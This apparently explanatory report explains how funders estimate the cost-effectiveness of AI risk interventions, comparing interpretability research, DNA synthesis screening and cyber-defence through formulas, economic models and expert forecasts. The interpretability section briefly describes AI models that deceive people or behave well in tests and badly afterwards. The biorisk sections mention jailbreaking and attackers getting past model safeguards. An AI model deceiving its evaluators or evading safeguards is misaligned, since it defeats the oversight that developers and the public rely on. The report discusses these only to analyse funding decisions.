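# Allocating philanthropic and government funding across AI risk interventions: how cost-effectiveness estimates are built and where they break down

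## The funding decision and how an estimate is put together

Foundations, companies and governments fund work to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These risks range from computer crime to deliberately caused pandemics and a loss of human control over AI systems, and the projects are just as varied. To choose among them, a funder can estimate each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its expected benefit by its cost, using the same unit throughout to rank different kinds of projects together. Health agencies have compared vaccines this way for decades, and transport departments have compared road barriers, taking most of their numbers from trials and accident records. Few such records exist for AI, and none exist for the worst harms because those harms have not happened.

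Suppose a foundation has $100 million and three proposals, each of which could use the whole sum. A research group wants to expand its work on interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. A nonprofit wants more DNA suppliers to adopt synthesis screening, which means checking what customers order. A security organisation wants to defend hospitals and water utilities against cyberattacks. Some funders make this choice with a written calculation and others rely on the judgement of experienced staff, but both need at least a rough idea of the same few quantities.

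### What each proposal would do

Training adjusts the billions of numbers in a model such as a chatbot until it gives good answers. Programmers do not write the model's behaviour themselves, so reading the code does not show why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers record which internal values are active as the model works and look for patterns that match something recognisable, such as a language, a person's name or an attempt to mislead. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

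The hoped-for benefit is detecting dangerous models. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba describes the danger as models that deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. Such a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and inspecting its internals might reveal a problem that talking to it would not. The developer could then retrain it, restrict it or hold it back. Even if the research succeeds, it prevents harm only if the method catches something that cheaper tests miss, the developer uses it on the dangerous model, and somebody acts on a bad result even when that delays a product.

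A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. In synthesis screening, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and its staff check who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason for the order. Screening is relevant to AI risk because AI could give people the knowledge to make a pathogen. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an article by a large American grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, leading AI systems outperform human experts in virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. But someone with excellent instructions still needs physical material, and screening makes that material harder to get, whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook.

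Screening checks sequences against a list of known dangers, so it may miss one that resembles nothing on the list. Because AI could help people create many kinds of biological threat, Zaremba prefers "pathogen-agnostic" measures, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which work whatever the germ is. The same plan also calls for making dangerous materials harder to get, which would include screening.

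Cyber-defence means finding and fixing software weaknesses and limiting the damage of attacks. Nearly every large program contains mistakes that let an outsider do things its makers didn't intend. An attacker who finds such a mistake first can steal data or shut down a service. If a defender finds it first, the maker can write a correction (a patch), which protects each user from that attack once they install it. AI models speed up the search for both attackers and defenders. The benefit therefore comes from defenders repeatedly finding mistakes first, and from reaching users who install patches late or not at all. One example of this work is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment that the company announced in September 2026. It gives the people who protect essential services subsidised access to OpenAI's security models, along with training and technical support.

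### The formula

For all three proposals the estimate has the same form:

*benefit per dollar = baseline risk × relative reduction × probability of success × counterfactual share × size of the harm ÷ cost*

- Baseline risk is the probability of the harm in a given period if nobody funds the work.
- Relative reduction is the fraction of that risk which the work removes if it succeeds.
- Probability of success is the chance that the work does what its proposal promises: a method that detects deception, say, or a screening system that suppliers adopt.
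- Counterfactual share is the part of the result that would not have come about without this grant.
- Size of the harm is how bad the event would be, in whatever unit the funder has chosen.
- Cost is the full cost of the work over the period, including money from other funders.

In an invented example, a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years. A $100 million project has a 30% chance of success, would remove a fifth of the risk if it succeeded, and has a counterfactual share of one half. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 0.0003, so the project lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. That averts 3,000 expected deaths at about $33,000 each. If the baseline risk is 0.1% instead, the project averts 300 expected deaths at about $330,000 each. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a tenfold error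 in any of them causes a tenfold error in the estimate, even if the analyst has measured the others carefully.

The counterfactual share is the easiest factor to count twice by mistake. Let *B* be the baseline risk, *R* the relative reduction, *P* the probability of success, and *q* the chance that someone else would pay for the same work. The expected risk is *B*(1 − *PR*) with the grant and *B*(1 − *qPR*) without it. The grant therefore reduces expected risk by *BPR*(1 − *q*), where 1 − *q* is the counterfactual share. An analyst who has already lowered the baseline risk because others will probably act, and then multiplies by 1 − *q*, has discounted for the same thing twice. The formula also holds only if the work would have been done equally well and at the same time under the other funder. Often the same work would have happened later, say by two years, in which case the grant provides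 two years of protection.

The three proposals differ greatly in how much of this a funder can observe. Ordinary cybercrime happens every day, so the baseline risk and the size of the harm can be combined into one figure, the expected yearly loss, which insurers and police forces can estimate from past incidents. Past losses are a poor guide, though, to an attack that disables many essential systems at once. The relative reduction is harder to estimate, because an attacker who fails at one hospital may go on to the next, and then the fall in attacks on protected hospitals overstates the good done. The counterfactual share is uncertain too, because many organisations would have bought commercial security anyway. According to Zaremba, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, expects to concentrate on organisations with fewer resources because large companies can spend heavily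 on their own systems.

For synthesis screening, the probability of success is fairly easy to observe, because a supplier either uses the software or does not, and a tester can place a suspicious order and see what arrives. The baseline risk is harder to estimate. It depends on how many people would try to cause a pandemic and how many of them could do it, and there is no series of past cases to count. The relative reduction depends on what buyers do after a supplier refuses their order. Some would give up, but others would look for a supplier that does not screen or try to assemble the sequence from harmless-looking fragments.

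Interpretability gives a funder the least to observe. The cost is clear, but the baseline risk rests on argument and forecasts, the probability of success depends on how success is defined, and the relative reduction depends on how companies act under commercial pressure. AI companies also do this research themselves, which makes the counterfactual share doubtful. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps AI safety and interpretability work in-house because it has for-profit value as well as public benefit. An outside grant adds the most where the company has no such motive, for instance in checking whether its methods work as well as it believes.

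### Marginal returns and counterfactual effects

A funder with $100 million to place needs the marginal return, which is what the next dollar achieves. Past results give the average return over all the dollars so far, and the two can point in opposite directions. Imagine a programme to which funders have given $60 million in three instalments, the most useful work coming first:

| Total spent | Expected deaths averted | Added by the latest $20 million | Average per $1 million |
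|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| $40 million | 300 | 100 | 7.5 |
| $60 million | 350 | 50 | 5.8 |
| $80 million (proposed) | 375 | 25 | 4.7 |

A rival programme averts a steady 4 expected deaths per $1 million, so another $20 million would avert 80 there, compared with 25 in the older programme. The older programme still looks better on its average to date, at 5.8 per $1 million, and its average would remain above 4 even after it spent another $20 million. Returns don't always fall smoothly. A new research group may achieve little until it can afford enough computing power, and then achieve a good deal.

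Funders often express a marginal return as a multiple of another funder's. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Its reasons mostly concern who gives the money. Good Ventures declines some promising grants, and conservative policy groups, for example, may be a poor fit for it. The source of funding also affects a policy group's standing, so an organisation that works on European policy benefits from visibly European funders. Many grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from a single source, so a dollar from elsewhere lets Good Ventures add roughly another dollar, which Coefficient Giving calls an implicit "match".

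Such a match doubles the donor's effect only if the second dollar had no other use. If a dollar does *v* units of good at the grantee and *m* units at the next-best place Good Ventures would have put it, the outside dollar brings about *v* directly and *v* − *m* through the match. If the grantee is no better than the alternative, the match adds nothing. If it is one and a half times as good, the outside donor achieves a total of 2*m*. The range of 2 to 5 is Coefficient Giving's own belief, which it supported with reasons but no calculation in an article meant to attract donors. The direction is plausible, but the size deserves less trust, and the estimate was made before Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its own spending on AI.

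### Units of benefit

People working on these problems measure benefits in different units. In computer security the natural measure is dollars of loss avoided, and in public health it is deaths averted. Funders who worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, often count basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a reduction of one hundredth of a percentage point in the probability of catastrophe. Research managers count research-years, which measure input rather than benefit. If a researcher with computing power costs $500,000 a year, $100 million buys 200 research-years whether or not anyone finds anything, and the funder still has to estimate how much risk a research-year removes.

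With about 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) averts 800,000 expected deaths. A project that achieves this reduction for every $1 billion spent therefore averts an expected death for $1,250. To include financial losses, an analyst can use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. At $10 million per life, preventing $1 billion of cybercrime losses is worth as much as averting 100 deaths.

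Each of these steps involves a moral choice. Governments usually infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safety or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. Richer people can pay more, so an analyst who uses each country's own figure gives less weight to a death in a poor country. Analysts must also decide whether to weight deaths by age. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that a former White House official, Taylor Budowich, attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for having written in 2010 that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Many readers will find the comparison distasteful, but a funder who counts all deaths equally has also chosen a ratio, which is one. The choice matters when a funder compares a project that guards against a disease that kills mainly small children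 with one that guards against a failure of hospital computers.

Counting future people makes the largest difference, and the figure of $1,250 leaves them out. A funder who thinks extinction is bad chiefly because it would prevent all later generations will put the value of a basis point far higher, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Measured in basis points, however, preventing a pandemic that would kill 100 million people and leave civilisation to recover counts for almost nothing, since a disaster of that size barely changes the probability of extinction. The same unit favours interpretability, because a loss of control over AI is among the harms that could be permanent, while most of the benefits of cyber-defence would show up only if measured in dollars. The choice of unit can therefore determine much of the ranking before any evidence is considered.

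### Who has the money

A $100 million grant is large in this field today, but two years ago it would have been extraordinary. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the work) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

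These are commitments, and some cover several years: $68 million for the research group Epoch AI, for example, is meant to last three years. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies that all donors together gave about $450–750 million for AI safety. One grantmaker now expects to exceed that total by itself. Philanthropic spending on synthesis screening was much smaller, probably between $1 million and $10 million a year as late as 2024. A further $100 million would be at least ten times what donors then gave in a year, so the results of the earlier spending are weak evidence of what the new money would achieve.

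The OpenAI Foundation has far more wealth but a short record of giving. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, puts its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants that year at about $41 million. The contrast is a little unfair, because the foundation began 2025 with only $14 million and received its stake in the restructured company during the year. Its giving has since sped up. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), puts its approved grant commitments at $1 billion for the eight months to December 2026 and its payments at several hundred million dollars.

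Only part of that goes to AI risk. In June 2026 Zaremba, who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, wrote that it was completing more than $130 million of grants across biosecurity, cyber-defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had announced $100 million for the life sciences in April. In September it announced more than $125 million for open health datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) presents as a way to speed up research on many diseases. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) adds $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. Together, these health and community grants come to about twice the June figure for AI resilience. Over the longer term the foundation plans to put $25 billion into AI resilience and the life sciences, but it has not published how the money will be divided between them.

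OpenAI's separate $1 billion for cyber-defence comes from the company and consists largely of subsidised access and services. The price a customer would have paid for a model's help may be well above what it costs OpenAI to provide it, so an analyst has to decide which to count as the cost in an estimate.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Olson calculated that the 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, which makes the stake worth about $88 billion on paper. Anthropic suggested using the fund for donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of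 people and help for workers whom AI displaces. Since safety and interpretability research stays inside the company, the fund may add little to any of the three proposals.

More private money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, provided both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan points out the awkward consequence that the budgets of groups that scrutinise AI companies come to depend on those companies' share prices.

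Governments spend more than philanthropists in two of the three fields, though mostly for broader purposes. The US federal government spent around $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023. Most biosecurity funding goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how germs cause illness. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main American civilian agency for cyber-defence, had a budget of just under $3 billion in 2024. Public funding for work on AI models themselves has been much smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, began in 2023 with £100 million.

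Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, and it sees more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them. It has shortened its reviews to cope. A typical grant now needs only one sign-off besides that of the person who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It also argues that money now is worth more than the same money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. For the foundation with $100 million, the marginal return on each proposal therefore depends partly on how many capable people the applicants can recruit, and how soon.

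## Economic models of how much to spend and how to divide it

A foundation with a fixed budget of $100 million has to decide how to divide it. A government has to decide how large the budget should be, as does a donor choosing how much of a fortune to give away. Economists have built a few models of how much a society should spend on reducing AI risk. Other models, mostly older and simpler, address how to split a fixed sum among projects.

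### How large a total?

The best-known calculation is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large, so Jones asks what people would pay to reduce it if they cared only about their own lives. The baseline version of the model has five ingredients:

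- Risk: there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, at the end of a fixed period.
- Removable share: spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Effectiveness: spending one full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and spending another year's GDP removes half of what remains.
- Length of the dangerous period: ten years, with the same share of GDP spent in each.
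- Value of life: $10 million for an average American of about 40. Ten years later that person has fewer years left to lose, so Jones lowers the figure to $7.5 million. After discounting, it equals about 120 years of average consumption.

Multiplying 120 by 1% and by one half gives 0.6, so people would give up 60% of a year's GDP to be rid of the removable risk. Jones then derives a condition under which the best amount to spend is nothing at all:

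*effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1*

At the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. But in lecture slides from July 2025, Jones points out that the best amount falls to zero if the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness is five times smaller. Estimates of these quantities commonly differ by more than a factor of five.

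Jones allowed for the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with random inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the effectiveness from 0 to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years.

| Version | Average share of GDP | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People count only their own lives | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
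| They also value one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk ranges up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the first version, recommended spending falls between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the runs, so the recommendation is nearly always either nothing or a very large programme. The summary of the final chapter by Jones keeps the working paper's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. For the United States, that means more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

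These totals look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, yet the baseline plan spends 1.58 years' worth of GDP (15.8% a year for ten years) to eliminate two-thirds of it. The error seems to be in the factor for years. The condition includes the tenfold increase in safety from spending for ten years instead of one, but omits the tenfold increase in cost. If the number of years is included on both sides, it cancels, leaving 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The first dollar then buys about 30 cents' worth of safety, or 42 cents without a rounding step in the formula, so the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero. A rough recalculation with the same random ranges suggests that only about one run in six would justify any spending, compared with two in three in the original.

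The effectiveness figure is a pessimistic guess, so it does not show that society should spend nothing. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, it implies that the first basis point of risk reduction costs close to $900 billion. At $10 million per life, a basis point is worth about $340 billion to 340 million Americans. A programme that reduced risk by a basis point for $10 billion would therefore be an excellent purchase, even for a government that ignored foreigners and future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have made a similar case for governments using standard cost-benefit analysis. How much spending is justified therefore depends mostly on how much it reduces risk. Jones has no data on this and lists it among the open questions in the slides.

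Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the cost of fighting Covid-19 was fairly well defined, but the cost of making AI safe is not. Many proposed safety measures would also change how fast companies develop AI, so their cost includes AI benefits that would be delayed or lost. Jones assumes that spending on safety leaves AI development unchanged. That is about right for a grant to a DNA supplier, but much less so for a rule that makes a company hold back a model until researchers have inspected it.

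In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare two futures to work out how much risk would be acceptable in return for the benefits of AI. In one, AI never takes over the main decisions in the economy, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI does take over and growth is much faster, but there is some probability that everyone dies at once. They look for the probability at which the two futures are equally good in expectation.

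The acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a coefficient of 1, the acceptable risk is 45%. It falls to 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5 and to about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2. (The paper's text prints the 0.28% figure as "0.0028%", but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) When the coefficient is above 1, wealth can improve life only up to a limit, so faster growth can add only so much.

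The low figures also depend on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. The table implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which is roughly the ratio one gets by measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting the level at $1. If it were set at $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk with a coefficient of 1.5 would be about 9%, not 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. That may well be true, but turning an acceptable risk into a budget again requires knowing what the spending achieves.

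Inside an AI company, computing power ("compute") is often scarcer than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute to develop stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. If a regulator wants more safety research, the compute can come from customers, who then get less service, or from the development of stronger models, which delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

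Gan finds that the better source of compute for safety work depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use once development is finished. If that share is above 63.5%, delaying development would deprive customers of a lot, so it is better to take the compute from customers now. Below 63.5%, it is better to take it from development. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months' use, most of the extra safety work comes early, and the probability of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an input taken from an example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the results as conditional on such judgements. If the input is 25%, the same policy lowers the probability to 14%. Outside funders cannot move a company's chips, but judging by the model, a grant for interpretability may achieve little if the researchers can't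 get compute.

### Dividing a fixed sum

A government that accepted Jones's figure and set aside $310 billion a year would still not know whether to fund interpretability, synthesis screening or cyber-defence, because the model uses a single number for the effectiveness of all spending. Even if the large total is justified, the right amount for one of the three could be zero.

A funder should divide a budget so that the last dollar spent on each intervention does the same amount of good. If the last dollar spent on screening averts more deaths than the last dollar spent on cyber-defence, the funder can do better by moving a dollar from cyber-defence to screening. Since returns usually diminish, each move narrows the gap. The funder should stop when the marginal returns are equal, or when there is no money left to move.

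How the money should be divided depends on how fast returns diminish. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending on an option adds the same benefit. If the benefit from spending *x* on an option is *a* × ln *x*, the marginal return is *a*/*x*. Setting the marginal returns of two options equal, *a*₁/*x*₁ = *a*₂/*x*₂, gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *a*₁/*a*₂, so an option that produces twice as much benefit from each doubling should get twice as much money.

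With logarithmic returns, small mistakes about the coefficients waste little money. Suppose a funder believes the coefficients are 2 to 1 and splits $100 million accordingly, when they are in fact equal. The result is as good as an even split of $94.3 million, so the mistake wastes about 6% of the budget. But a funder who believes 10 to 1 when the truth is 1 to 1 wastes 42%, and errors of that size are quite possible for AI risk. With constant returns, the best choice is to give everything to the option with the highest return. A funder who mistakenly picks an option half as good as the other loses half the potential benefit.

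Funders have used curves that lie between these two. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient Giving tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. But for the global health charity GiveWell, it used a flatter curve, on which doubling the spending lowers the marginal return by about 23% rather than by half. On that curve, an option with twice the coefficient should get about six times the money. Two funders who agree on how much better one option is could therefore still divide the same budget very differently if they use different curves.

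A funder also has to count what others spend. Suppose three fields have equal coefficients and logarithmic returns, and other donors already spend $300 million, $150 million and $50 million on them. Our foundation should give its whole $100 million to the third field, bringing it level with the second, because an extra dollar achieves more where less has been spent. In the previous section's figures, technical AI safety had received far more philanthropic money than synthesis screening. If returns are logarithmic, this favours screening unless the coefficient for AI safety is larger by a similar factor.

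Why should anyone expect returns to be logarithmic? One argument, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, concerns research problems that somebody has to solve only once. Let the problem have a difficulty *D*, so that it is solved when total spending reaches *D* and not before. Nobody knows *D*, even to the nearest factor of ten. If every order of magnitude between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* is equally likely, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

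*ln(z/L) ÷ ln(U/L)*

Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models could cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion to develop. The first $100 million of total spending has a one in three chance of success, and each doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points. Failure rules out the easy cases, so if the first $100 million produces nothing, the next $100 million has a 15% chance. After $1 billion without success, another $100 million has a chance of only about 4%. These figures assume that the problem can be solved. If there is an even chance that no such method exists, the initial figures should be halved, and the chance after a long run of failures should be cut by more than half.

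Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument to research fields, which contain many problems. If the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, each doubling of total spending solves problems of about the same total value. This roughly holds whether researchers choose problems well or badly. It can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it doesn't apply where a single discovery is worth more than all the others combined. Interpretability could be such a case if one reliable test for deception mattered more than everything else researchers learned.

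*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that if returns are logarithmic, the fraction of a problem solved by doubling the effort on it should differ between problems by a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000 at most. The size of the harm and the amount already spent can differ by much more, so large differences in cost-effectiveness would come mainly from those two quantities. A funder can at least look up past spending.

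The argument from unknown difficulty fits interpretability better than our other two proposals. Persuading DNA suppliers to screen and installing patches in hospitals are both closer to a known task repeated many times, so the return may stay fairly constant until the willing suppliers or hospitals run out, and then drop. In interpretability, several years without success could mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) formally models this ambiguity, with a problem-solver who must choose between working longer on existing ideas and searching for new ones. A funder who knows only that past grants failed can't tell which of these to support.

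### Defences that depend on one another

Unlike the options considered so far, two defences against the same attack affect each other's value, so the benefit of funding one depends partly on the money spent on the other. For example, someone who wants to make a pathogen might need both instructions from an AI model and DNA from a supplier. The attacker must get past the model's safeguards (training to refuse such requests, or filters that block its answers) and then past the supplier's screening. If the two barriers work independently, the attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each.

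Suppose such attacks would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 1% if neither barrier existed. Safeguards that stop 90% of attackers would reduce this to 0.1%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Screening that stops 90% would achieve the same by itself. Adding the two separate estimates gives a gain of 1.8 points, which is more than the entire 1% risk. Together they reduce the risk to 0.01%, so whichever comes second adds only 0.09 points, a tenth of what it would add alone. Before funding screening, the foundation therefore has to estimate how effective the safeguards on AI models will be during the years that matter.

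Assuming independence is optimistic. People who are clever or determined enough to get around a model's safeguards are probably also better than average at deceiving a DNA supplier, which would make the combined risk higher than the product of the two probabilities. An attacker might also use a model without safeguards, in which case DNA screening keeps its full value.

Some defences make each other more valuable. If two suppliers sell the same DNA and only one of them screens, an attacker will order from the other. Screening at the first does almost nothing until the second adopts it, and the second supplier's adoption then seems to produce the entire benefit. Similarly, an interpretability test and a rule that obliges companies to act on its results could each look worthless in an estimate that assumes the other is absent. In such cases it makes more sense to estimate the value of the whole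 package and compare it with its cost.

Projects can also affect one another's value simply by being large. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two disasters, each of which is certain to halve society's future consumption unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. Society would give up 40% to prevent either disaster if the other were still going to happen, so an ordinary appraisal of each project would approve both. But society does best to prevent only one. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more, and they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than it costs. Preventing both is worth 60% of consumption, less than the 80% found by adding their separate values.

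Martin and Pindyck also give an example of three disasters where preventing each one passes the test. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, because preventing it has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. But if society can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent the second and third and not the first. When they applied the method to seven real threats, including pandemics, bioterrorism and climate change, the best set to prevent varied with people's patience and aversion to risk, as a chart reproduced in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows.

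This effect is negligible for a $100 million grant, which is too small to change a country's consumption, but it matters to a government considering spending 8% of GDP on AI risk and similar sums on pandemics and climate change. Martin and Pindyck measure disasters by lost consumption, so in their model the risk of one disaster makes preventing another more valuable, because people expect to be poorer. Extinction risk, by contrast, makes preventing other disasters less valuable. If there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, a programme that would save lives from another cause after that loses 20% of its expected value.

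### Spending now or later

A funder can also invest the money and give it later. Waiting does more good if the investment grows faster than the marginal return on grants falls. Total spending on a field can rise quickly. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments, for example, nearly tripled from 2025 to 2026. If a field's total spending triples in a year, each year's returns are logarithmic and the opportunities stay the same, a dollar next year will do a third as much good as a dollar now, so the funder would have to triple the money in a year to break even. New organisations create new opportunities, so the actual fall in marginal returns is probably smaller, but few investments could make up for even half of it.

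Coefficient Giving argues for early spending partly because it thinks that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and a grant that matures after that could be too late. It also expects a wave of new donations, and organisations would have to grow before the money arrives. In a separate statement on its giving, it says that funders with available cash should spend sooner, because others who will eventually spend more can't yet sell their assets. A shortage of people to assess grants strengthens the argument. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach anyone. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but the claim is consistent with Coefficient Giving's complaint that it lacks staff time.

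Early grants sometimes greatly increase what an organisation can later raise. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes Timaeus, a small interpretability research group that raised about $600,000 in 2023. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, the recipient of a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The post credits Timaeus with a fifth of that grant, and so values the early donations at 53 times their original size. People who had made some of those donations wrote the post, and they started from a group they already knew had succeeded. The multiple also measures later funding rather than reduction in risk. Showing that early giving generally has this effect would require the record of all similar grants from 2023, including the failures.

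Gan's model gives a more general reason to start early. Safety knowledge gained at the beginning of a dangerous period reduces the risk in every month that follows, while the same knowledge gained near the end reduces it only in the last few months. This reasoning depends on the knowledge keeping its value, which Gan's baseline assumes. But a method for inspecting today's models may not work on models built three years from now.

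The main reason to wait is to learn more. Suppose one of two programmes works and the other is useless, but nobody can yet tell which. A funder who picks one now has an even chance of wasting everything. If a year's delay would reveal the answer, waiting doubles the expected benefit of each dollar, which could outweigh a considerable fall in marginal returns. But often the only way to get that information is to fund both programmes on a small scale and measure the results. In that case the funder should spend a little now and hold back the rest.

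Uncertainty about future funds is another reason to keep a reserve. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the size of the expected wave of funding depends on the price of "extremely volatile assets", largely stakes in AI companies, and on the share of them that owners give away. Suppose that total spending next year is equally likely to be $1 billion or $5 billion. With logarithmic returns, the expected value of an extra dollar is 1.8 times what it would be if spending were certain to be $3 billion, because an extra dollar does much more good when spending is low. To benefit from this, a donor has to keep the reserve in something other than AI shares, which would lose value at the same time as other donors' savings.

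Timing also affects the three proposals differently. Interpretability researchers may need years to develop a usable method, so funding that comes late may produce results only after the dangerous period has passed. A patch works at once, but it loses value as the software changes and attackers find new weaknesses, so cyber-defence needs money every year. Screening falls between the two, because suppliers can adopt the software within months and the protection lasts as long as they keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date and buyers cannot easily get DNA elsewhere.

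## Expert surveys and forecasts of risk and of what safeguards achieve

Jones guessed how far safety spending reduces risk because he had no data on it. Funders who want more than one economist's guess often use expert elicitation, in which a panel of specialists gives probabilities and the funder takes the median. For synthesis screening, a panel has estimated two factors in the formula, the baseline risk and how far safeguards would lower it. For interpretability, the closest equivalent is a survey that ranked research areas.

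### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

The largest such study of biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how their answers would change under various AI scenarios.

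The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The experts thus thought this capability would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with about 0.3 for the superforecasters. Funders of AI safety are paying to remove this added risk, so the fourfold disagreement about its size matters more to them than the near-agreement about the starting point.

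In another scenario, AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if governments and companies took two measures. The first was a set of AI safeguards that would keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody outside the company could download and alter them, and have companies defend them against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). The second was a law in the major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Together, the measures would remove 68% of the total risk and about 90% of the part that AI had added.

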